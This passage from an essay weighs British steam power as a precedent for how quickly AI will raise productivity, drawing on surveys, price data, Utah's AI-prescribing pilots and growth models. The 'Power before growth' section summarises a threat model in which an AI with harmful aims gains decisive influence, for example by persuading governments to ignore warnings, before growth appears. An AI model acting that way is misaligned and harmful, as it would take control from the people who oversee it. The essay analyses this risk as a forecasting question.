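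Without AI, the same work would have taken 252 + 88 = 340 hours, so AI cut the time by 26%. That is well below the 45% implied by Merali's experiments and almost the same as the 27% that Acemoglu assumed. The workers estimated the saving themselves and may not have judged it well, but it is a reason to doubt that savings on short, well-defined tasks carry over fully to ordinary jobs.

If people spent all the time AI saves them on equally useful work, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. But when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Some workers may be using the saved time to reduce the pressure they are under rather than to do more work. Executives could also easily miss a 2%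 gain spread over several years. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

AI is also spread thinly across jobs. Bick and colleagues found that in four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. It is most common for reading documents to gather technical information, but 39% of the people who do that task don't use AI for it. Nobody in their sample used it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. Similarly, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer areas, such as marketing or IT.

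Counting users makes AI look further ahead of steam than it is, because the count leaves out how much users depend on the technology. In 1870 almost half of British steam power was still in mining and cotton textiles, while farms and most services had hardly any. But a deep mine depended on its engine, and a steam-powered cotton mill stopped when the engine did. AI has reached most kinds of office work within four years, but few firms would have to close if it failed for a day.

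### Cheaper power and cheaper answers

Steam power became cheaper very slowly. By Crafts's figures, one horsepower cost £33.50 a year in 1760 and £13.40 in 1850, a fall of about 1% a year before adjusting for inflation. The purchase price of the engines themselves rose from £42 per horsepower in 1760 to £60 in 1830.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of steam power did. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. At the rate the price of steam power fell before 1850, a drop of that size would have taken more than 500 years.

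These prices are for matching an old model's performance. A firm that always buys the best model saves much less, and an AI agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. The test is also narrow, so a small model can do well on it but be worse at other work.

A more important difference is that price held steam back much more than it holds back AI. Mill owners who could use water had good reason to wait for cheaper steam. With AI, the user's time often costs more than the model. Suppose an analyst who costs $50 an hour needs two hours to write a report, or one hour with $1 worth of AI. AI cuts the cost of the report from $100 to $51. If the price of AI then falls by 99%, the cost falls only to $50.01. To save much more, the firm has to reduce the analyst's remaining hour, perhaps by checking the report differently or by no longer asking for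 one. Similarly, factories that adopted electric motors saved much more by changing their layout than from cheaper power.

Falling prices matter more for work that AI would do without any human involvement. If an agent needs $500 of computing to do a job that would cost $300 in wages, nobody will use it, but at $5 almost everyone will. Lower prices could therefore speed up AI's spread considerably, but mainly where firms are willing to let it work alone.

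### Decades or years?

The argument that AI will take decades to spread rests on how slowly organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Better methods can appear every few months, but firms, professions and regulators still have to decide how to use them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor were among those who pointed out that AI use in 2024, though widespread, took up only a small share of working hours, and this is still true.

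Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, makes a similar argument in *Big tech transitions are slow*. Someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines first had to become lighter and more efficient, and people had to redesign machines and workplaces around them. Crawford's example shows that people can correctly predict a technology's effects without knowing how long they will take.

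Crafts expected AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity had. In the University of Sussex summary, he says that Western societies have become better at exploiting new technology because they have better science, spend more on research and have more sophisticated capital markets. The speed of computing and the number of AI users also support the case for a much shorter wait. About half of American workers used a computer when productivity growth took off in the mid-1990s, and nearly the same share now use AI.

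There is strong evidence that delays have become shorter since steam, but three cases are too few to show that they shrink each time, and the pattern depends on the starting dates. Steam took about 80 years, electricity about 40, and computing 14 if the count runs from IBM's personal computer to 1995. Extending that sequence suggests that AI might take only a few years. Counting from the first practical machine instead gives 138 years for steam (from Newcomen's engine to 1850), about 40 for electricity, and 44 for computing (from UNIVAC to 1995). By that count, computing was no faster than electricity.

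The share of working hours assisted by AI is a better guide to how fast AI is spreading than any of these dates. It rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, about 1.26 points a year. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach a quarter in about 15 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, about 28% a year, it will get there in less than six years.

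The difference matters a great deal for growth. Suppose that AI goes on saving time at today's rate and that people turn all of it into output. With AI used in a quarter of working hours, the time saved would rise from 2.2% to 8.7%:

**slow path: about 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year for 15 years**

**fast path: about 1.1 percentage points a year for under six years**

The slow path would match steam at its peak, and the fast path would be well above steam but below computing in the late 1990s.

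Recent evidence does not clearly favour either path. New technologies often gain users at an accelerating rate early on, which supports the fast path. But about three-quarters of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users, and few new users will remain once a large majority of workers have adopted AI. After that, growth has to come from people using AI for more of their work. Bick and colleagues expect this to happen, because workers who have learned to use AI for one task tend to try it on others. But they find that the weekly hours people spend using AI at work, among those who use it there, have stayed flat since late 2024.

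## Does deployment as software remove the old delays?

A steam engine helped only the mine or mill where it stood. Somebody had to build it, carry it there, put up a house for it and keep it supplied with coal, and the next user had to do all of this again. With AI, a provider does most of the equivalent work once, at its data centre, for many customers.

The argument for a faster transition starts from that difference. Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Customers reach it over networks they already have, and the company can move them all to an improved version at once. An AI agent can also work with the email, spreadsheets and websites that people already use, so a firm needs no new machinery. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects AI that can do people's jobs to spread much as skilled workers do when they join an economy, and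 faster than cars or trains did.

| What slowed steam in Britain | With AI as software |
|---|---|
| Each user had to buy, house and maintain an engine | Users share the provider's computers |
| Coal was expensive far from the mines | An answer costs about the same anywhere with a connection |
| Owners had to replace or rebuild an engine to get a better one | The provider replaces the model for everyone |
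| Engineers had to adapt engines and machinery to each other | An agent can use tools designed for people |

The cost of installation helped keep high-pressure engines out of Lancashire's mills for decades, whereas a firm that rents an AI model has nothing to install and no old machinery to scrap.

The last row of the table is easy to overrate, because an agent that works with a firm's existing tools also leaves the firm's way of working in place. The first electric motors did the same in factories that kept their old shafts and belts. Software makes it quicker to start using AI, but managers still have to decide who does what and which steps to drop.

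### Data centres and checking

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips and electricity. The AI boom has already doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. One scenario for automating office work, discussed below, involves tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so construction could still slow AI down.

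People also have to check what AI produces. Frey, writing in Social Europe, calls this the "verification tax" and argues that earlier software largely avoided it, because spreadsheets don't produce made-up arithmetic. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, filed a court motion with citations made up by an AI system, and the opposing lawyers discovered them. Frey contrasts two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, in standardised work that was easy to evaluate. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting.

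The 19% is out of date because the programmers used models from early 2025, but the time people spend checking limits the gain from faster or cheaper models. If a lawyer needs four hours to check a contract that once took ten hours to write, even instant drafts let the lawyer finish only two and a half contracts in the time one used to take.

### A delay set by rules

In medicine, the law decides who may do the checking and when they may stop. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the state relaxes the checks in stages:

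- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample of its decisions every week.

The system may treat only adults and may prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments from a list approved in advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

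This service was quick to offer because it is software, but rules determine how quickly it can grow. In the first stage, doctors still see every case, so it saves them little work. But progress through the stages depends on the number of patients, not on dates, so a popular app could pass through the first two in weeks.

Riskier treatments would need much longer trials. If 500 patients in a row came to no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no cases. A regulator could reasonably want that evidence for a heart drug, though it may be unnecessary for an acne cream. Some harms also take months or years to appear, however many patients sign up.

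An earlier Utah pilot shows that permission can also be fragile. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs, with doctors checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. In defence of the pilot, Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that neither the company nor the public has reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

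Liability is also unsettled. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) says Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for the system's mistakes. The pharmacist adds that Utah will need licensing rules for AI prescribers once the pilot ends. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided how far such companies are responsible. Utah can waive only its own laws, so it cannot decide whether federal law treats Nolla's system as a medical device that needs approval. Nolla could offer the same software in every other state tomorrow, but Utah's permission does not apply there.

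### How much work could software reach?

Even without such rules, software alone could not do all work. The share of work that people can do from home gives a rough idea of the limit, because an AI agent could in principle do that work through the same computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a language model to label the tasks in the US government's occupation database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. A 2020 study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that 37% of jobs, paying 46% of all wages, could be done entirely from home.

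These results are less similar than they look. In Epoch AI's data, all five top tasks can be done remotely in only 13% of occupations. The earlier study was about what people could manage from home during a pandemic, when they tolerated worse service than usual.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a broader measure that counts all management, professional, sales and office occupations as cognitive work. These occupations make up 62% of American employment, but they include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, so the figure probably overstates how much work software can do without a body.

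Wages are only part of an economy's costs. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of income at 60%, so multiplying each estimate by 0.6 gives a rough share of all costs:

| Measure | Share of labour | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% | 20% |
| Wages in jobs that people can do from home | 46% | 28% |
| Cognitive occupations | 62% | 37% |

These figures are for the United States. Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, estimate the share of tasks exposed to automation of all kinds, including physical machinery, in 124 countries. The share ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China and generally rises with income, so software would probably reach less of the work in poor countries.

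AI is still far from these limits. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 it affected tasks making up 14% of American work, and that people used it for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work. Their measure is conservative, since it gives half weight to tasks that AI only assists with.

Shares like these can mislead even when they are correct. Imas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that they treat the tasks within a job as separable. For example, an adviser who no longer reads a client's file may give the client worse advice when they meet.

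### How much could free work add?

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Thirty do paperwork and 70 make goods, and every item needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. An AI system then does all the paperwork at no cost. If the 30 clerks sit idle, output does not rise, because 70 people still make the goods. If all 30 learn to make goods, 100 people do what 70 did before, and output rises to 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43 times its old level.

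In general, if tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free, and the freed resources move to the remaining tasks:

**highest possible output = old output ÷ (1 − s)**

| Share of tasks that become free | Output rises to | Growth if this takes 10 years | Growth if this takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.43 times | 3.6% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 7.2% a year | 1.7% a year |
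| 0.84 | 6.25 times | 20% a year | 4.7% a year |

Quick deployment therefore makes the gain arrive sooner without making it larger. With a share of 0.3, deployment over ten years would bring annual growth close to the 3.74% of 1950–1973, the fastest in Britain's history. Growth from this source would then stop, unless AI took over more tasks.

The right share to use depends on whether capital grows as fast as output. Work that software could reach accounts for about 0.3 of all costs. But if investors add machines and buildings as fast as output grows, workers are the only limit, and the relevant figure is that work's share of wages, which is closer to 0.5.

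Neither share is large enough for Cotra's tenfold acceleration. Growth of 20–30% a year would multiply output by 6 to 14 in just ten years. If all of that growth came from tasks AI does for free, AI would have to do 84% to 93% of work, including most physical work.

### When one kind of work can replace another

In real economies, firms can partly substitute one task for another. Free design work, for example, could produce plans for a house that takes fewer hours to build. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks must be used in fixed proportions. If σ is 0.5 and one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 0.5% more of it relative to the other.

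Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of GDP. They hold the labour and capital used for all other tasks constant:

**output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP rises by less than a fifth. That seems remarkably little for infinite productivity, and one reason is that the freed workers do nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the gain is multiplied by another 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 1.5 here:

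| σ | Freed workers do nothing else | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1.50 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 0.5 | 1.50 times | 2.25 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

A real economy would probably fall between the two columns, at least for some years. Korinek and colleagues report that only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job in normal times take one outside cognitive work. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

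The value of σ matters even more, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have used so much more of it that its share rose.

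Epoch AI thinks σ is probably well above one. It cites the fall in American GDP of only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers had moved to working from home. This is weak evidence, because most of those people went on doing the same tasks at home, which doesn't show that more remote work can make up for missing in-person work. Epoch AI also cites estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which suggest a σ of about 4. But those estimates come from fairly small changes in the mix of workers, while Epoch AI's own scenarios increase the supply of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Those scenarios roughly double GDP if σ is 0.5 and raise it more than tenfold if σ is 10.

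Epoch AI also uses British cotton as an example of an industry that grew in importance as machines took it over, unlike farming, which shrank. But cotton grew largely because Britain could sell its cloth abroad. One country could do the same with AI services, but the whole world could not, because exports need a buyer in another country.

### Weak links

When σ is below one, the tasks that improve least, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold back the whole economy. As machines make other tasks cheap, more spending goes to the work that still needs people. Growth can continue only if machines keep taking over new tasks, which appears to have happened. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later TFP growth.

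The estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated each year. No records of this exist, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the numbers from published sources. In their main results, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The forecasts also depend on these numbers, although the idea of weak links does not.

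Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Growth on the fast path starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the rate on the slow path, so the United States would already have to be growing much faster than it is.

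In both futures the largest gains come late, because a few unautomated tasks can hold back overall growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links. Some readers think even the fast path is too slow. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) discusses a version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then on the grounds that automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to whether such bottlenecks seriously limit growth.

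### Could AI speed up physical work too?

All of these limits would loosen if AI could also build things. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs already demand real-time control and a good understanding of physical objects. Binder also considers the machines good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour would save its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, not counting the cost of electricity, repairs and the AI itself.

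To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used official tables that show what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. If factories could also make robots to do the work, most output could go into building more factories and robots. Binder calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months.

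Binder answers the bottleneck argument with the same formula as above. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could rise 20-fold (1 ÷ 0.05) before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3 and no movement of workers, gives only about a 3.6-fold rise. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people could move into the remaining jobs, which is easier to imagine for warehouse work than for surgery.

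The calculation also measures physical output, not GDP. Production of steel, machines and robots could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, if people spent most of their money on child care, medical care and other services from human beings. British cotton output grew very quickly in the 1780s but barely raised total national output.

Robots would bring back several delays that software avoids, because someone has to build, deliver and power each one. Binder accepts that the first stage would be slow, with electricity generation taking about four years to double, but expects factories to produce tens of millions of robots within a few years. Annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, according to Deloitte. This does not refute Binder's forecast, which applies only once AI can do all human cognitive work. Binder says current systems are not close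 to doing that.

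## What can the British precedent prove about AI?

Britain's measured growth stayed slow while the Industrial Revolution was under way. This single counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a technological revolution always raises measured growth quickly. Some sceptics rely on that assumption when they argue that AI can't be revolutionary because national productivity figures show so little sign of it.

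Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, tested whether American productivity growth in one decade predicts growth in the next. In data from 1948 to 2016, it explained less than 1% of the variation. The fifty observations overlap heavily because they come from fewer than seven separate decades, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a slow decade to continue or to treat it as a sign of faster growth to come.

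### Slow growth without a revolution

Most periods of slow growth contained no revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and about 1600. Historians pay so much attention to 1760–1830 because of what came afterwards. An observer today can't know what will follow, and has only impressive inventions and weak growth figures to judge from.

Plenty of impressive inventions led to much less than people expected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and supersonic passenger jets, which no longer fly. They think delay explains the weak productivity figures of the 2010s better than false hopes do, but they don't dismiss false hopes. To find out how often a slow start leads to a revolution, someone would have to list the technologies that experts once expected to transform the economy and count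 how many did. Britain would add one success to that list, but its history doesn't show how many failures belong there.

### How far weak figures should change a forecast

These probabilities are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI revolution is under way. Suppose also that weak productivity figures are 95% likely without a revolution and 80% likely with one, because revolutions can start slowly.

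Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match these beliefs. A revolution is under way in 200 of them, and 160 of those have weak figures. Of the other 800, 760 have weak figures. Someone who sees weak figures must be in one of these 920 worlds, so the chance of a revolution is:

**160 ÷ (160 + 760) = 17%**

If AI spreads so fast that weak figures are only 30% likely during a revolution, the 160 becomes 60 and the chance falls to 7%.

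| Chance of weak figures during a revolution | Chance of a revolution after seeing weak figures |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 100% | 21% |

The British precedent is a reason to choose a lower row of the table, where weak growth figures are less damaging to the case for a revolution. They are not good evidence for one in any row. In the last row, an extreme version of Syverson's J-curve, a revolution always makes measured growth look weak at first. Even then, weak figures raise the chance of a revolution by only one percentage point, because they are nearly as common without one.

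The starting point matters more than the choice between the lower rows. Someone who starts at 60%, because of what AI systems can already do, would still be at 56% under the 80% assumption and at 32% under the 30% one. British growth rates don't help in choosing that starting point. The example also applies only when growth figures are weak, and recent American growth in output per hour is close to its long-run average.

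### The faster AI spreads, the weaker the excuse

Steam's long delay is a good explanation for weak figures today only if AI spreads at something like the pace of steam. In that case, the wait for faster growth would be very long. Britain's fastest growth began 87 years after Watt's patent. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same delay would last until 2109.

Many people expect something in between. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought a gradual transition to advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution "but 10x-100x faster". At ten times the speed, 87 years becomes about nine, which would put the fastest growth around 2031. At a hundred times, it becomes about ten months, which would have put fast growth in 2023.

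Weak figures should therefore also change which kind of revolution people expect. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a fast revolution and 10% to a slow one like Britain's. Suppose they also think weak figures are 30% likely if there is a fast revolution, and 95% likely if there is a slow one or none. After weak figures, the chance of a fast revolution falls to 3%, while the chance of a slow one rises to 11%. Someone who accepts the British parallel should therefore respond to weak figures mainly by lowering the chance they give to a fast revolution.

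Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the more deeply a technology changes the economy, the longer its effects take to appear. This fits electric motors, which needed new factories. But without a time limit the argument is impossible to refute, because each disappointing year could count as evidence that AI's effects are deep. A limit could come from Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who says that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread and that a lag of three to five years for AI would be a huge change (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*, Fortune). If the 20 to 30 years are counted from 2022, then some time between 2042 and 2052 it would become hard to explain weak figures as a lag.

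### Can a fast revolution still be invisible?

Weak figures are compatible with a fast revolution if the decisive abilities have not arrived yet, as Dwarkesh Patel believes. He expects AI with human-like abilities within a decade or two. He argues that the effects could arrive suddenly because a few of the best people create a large share of the value in much office work, so AI might add little until it matches them.

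This view is consistent, but the British precedent does not support it. Britain had its new machines by 1800 and growth stayed slow for another thirty years, whereas Patel considers weak figures uninformative because the AI equivalent of those machines does not exist yet. He also expects the most important missing ability, learning on the job, to improve gradually over five to ten years, so some economic effects should appear during that time.

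A second possibility is that the abilities exist but are too new to have had much effect. A model released in October can't have raised productivity the previous June. This explanation is reasonable for a new model but becomes weaker as the model ages. Companies release new models every few months, so some model will always be too new to judge. The fair test is whether models from two or three years ago have raised productivity by now.

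Kokotajlo describes a case in which even that test would fail. If AI speeds up research enough, companies might develop far more powerful systems before the economy has absorbed earlier ones. Christiano disagreed, telling Kokotajlo that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could put them to work and speed up growth before much better versions exist.

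Serdar Ozkan, who works with Kalyani, suggests a third possibility, that AI may destroy the value of whatever it makes abundant. Suppose a design firm sells 100 leaflets at $50 each. With AI it sells 1,000 at $5, so its income is still $5,000. But if the price index records the fall in price, real output has increased tenfold. The gain disappears from the statistics only if the index misses that fall, or if customers make their own leaflets instead of buying them. Both could easily happen with AI. But low prices alone do not hide a gain, since historians can see cotton's growth clearly even though its price collapsed.

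### Power before growth

Weak growth would be little comfort if AI could do irreversible harm before it raised output. Kokotajlo argues that this is likely. He worries about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that AI may need different abilities to bring about this point than to speed up the economy, so the two need not happen at the same time.

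He gives several reasons why the loss of control could come first. To transform the economy, AI must do many jobs more cheaply than people can, whereas a single system that steered a political faction might be worth a million dollars a day. Factories take years to build, but Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI system with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to ignore the few people warning about it. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, adds that adopting a new technology can even slow growth at first.

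Kokotajlo uses European expansion as his historical example. By 1700, he writes, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. He thinks it was fairly clear by then that Europeans would dominate the world.

The economic historian Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* supports the claim that conquest began before fast growth, but gives reason to doubt that most of it was over by then. Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun, and 84% in 1914. Europe itself makes up 8%, so by 1800 they held only 27 of the 76 percentage points they would control outside Europe by 1914, or a little over a third. Hoffman's own recalculation for 1800 gives 36–51%, depending on how much of their claimed territory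 Europeans really controlled, which would raise the share to 37–57%. China and most of India still had their own rulers in 1700, so it is easier to show that conquest began before fast growth than that it was irreversible by then.

A commenter on the post objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was high by ancient standards, since over 6,000 years it would have multiplied the population by more than 4,000. Someone with good data on the leading countries would therefore have had some warning, even if world output looked normal.

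This objection weakens the precedent, but Spain is a better example for Kokotajlo than Britain. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires even though its population grew only slightly faster after 1500 (0.13% a year) than before (0.11%). Both conquests also happened before 1600, when English productivity probably began to grow.

These conquests depended on different technology from the later growth. Hoffman emphasises gunpowder weapons, armed ships, older weapons such as swords, and the training to use them all. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 167 men defeated an Inca imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. The example shows that a country can gain decisive power without fast economic growth, but not that a technology useful for both conquest and production will change the balance of power before it speeds up growth. Christiano still expects growth to speed up before any point of no return.

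If Kokotajlo is right, a government that waited for faster growth before regulating AI could act too late. That is a good reason not to use GDP as a warning sign, but it does not make a dangerous shift of power more likely.

### What different writers need the precedent to show

Kishtainy, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, uses Britain to predict a delay before AI raises measured growth. His argument works only if the causes of steam's delay also apply to AI. One cause was that the industries using steam were small, which has no close parallel today because people in most kinds of office work already use AI. His forecast therefore depends on how long firms need to reorganise, and American factories' adoption of electric motors is better evidence of that than British steam.

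DeLong concludes from steam, electricity and computing that AI's benefits will probably be "real but delayed". All three technologies succeeded, so they are better evidence for "delayed" than for "real". DeLong also accepts Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of about 1% over ten years, which does not rely on history. A small gain in the first decade would fit the British pattern, but so would a very large gain later. The precedent therefore does not support the idea that AI's total effect will be modest.

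ITIF uses the same growth figures for a different purpose, to answer people who expect AI to enrich a few owners while workers lose out, as they believe happened in Britain. ITIF replies that British productivity grew too slowly to create enough new output for either side to capture. This argument depends on the growth estimates being right, but not on any assumption about how fast AI will spread. It is slightly overstated, since output per worker still rose by a quarter between 1770 and 1830. It also gives no reassurance about AI, because if Britain had little to share, we can learn little from its experience about who would receive a large gain.

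A fourth use of the precedent is to support the broadest claim, that every general-purpose technology pays off late. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, cites this argument from Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, who use Engels' pause as evidence. But Engels' pause was a period when wages lagged behind output, which could happen however quickly a technology raised output. The claim also risks being circular. If writers call something a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy, every slow starter with that name will have paid off. Writers gave AI the name before it had transformed the economy, so its payoff is still a forecast.

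### Telling a hidden revolution from an absent one

National output looks weak in both cases, so other evidence is needed. Deciding beforehand what each result would mean also helps. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* grades indicators from "contradictory evidence" to "strong evidence" of an economic transformation. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because automation might raise it at first and lower it later, so a change in either direction could seem to confirm the theory.

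These observations would help to separate the two cases:

| What to observe | If a revolution is hidden | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that use AI most | Hours per unit of output fall sharply and sales volumes rise | They change about as much as other industries |
| Firms that adopted AI early | Their lead over similar firms grows each year | They gain no lasting lead |
| What executives report | More and more gains they have already made | Gains that are still in the future |
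| Time that AI saves | People produce more or work less | Checking and extra reading use it up |

The first row is the most direct lesson from Britain, where the revolution was hard to see in national output but obvious in cotton. Continuing the invented example, suppose that a boom like cotton's in at least one industry is 70% likely during an AI revolution and 10% likely otherwise. Finding one would raise the chance of a revolution from 17% to about 60%. Finding none would lower it to less than 7%.

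*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a test of this kind. The test used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted in which industries productivity growth would speed up through 2024, or in which growth in working hours would slow most after 2022. Growth in hours slowed most in industries that had kept surplus staff through 2021, which suggests an ordinary recovery from the pandemic.

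This is good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024. CSIS accepts that it does not rule out large effects within individual firms. The data also end when Americans were using generative AI in only about 4% of working hours, so the test could have missed even a useful technology. Repeating the test with 2026 figures would be much more informative.

CSIS also examines whether productivity is rising because output is growing faster or because hours worked are growing more slowly. American output grew by about 5% a year in 1995–2000, compared with a norm of 3%. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its earlier pace while hours have grown more slowly. This counts against a boom like the one in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence against an effect from AI, which could also let firms produce the same amount with fewer people.

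The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the third row. Lichtenberg reports that Kalyani, Ozkan and a colleague analysed about 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described future gains, and that share has held steady since 2023. If early adopters had finished reorganising, more of them should be reporting results by now. Investors' interest in the future may explain why the share is high, but not why it hasn't fallen.

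Heavy investment is a poor test of whether a revolution is under way, because it would also happen in a mistaken boom. Wachter uses AI spending to estimate that productivity will soon rise by a factor of about 2.7, assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even. The calculation shows how large a gain investors would have to expect for their spending to make sense, but it can't show that they are right.

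Time savings can mislead too. DeLong points out that if everybody writes three times as fast, everybody also has three times as much to read. Someone who used to spend 60% of the day writing and 40% reading would finish writing in 20% of a day, but would need 120% of a day to read everything. People come out ahead only if they used to spend more than three-quarters of their time writing. The calculation assumes that they read everything and that AI doesn't help them read, so it probably overstates the problem. But it shows why a survey of hours saved also needs a question about what people did with those hours.
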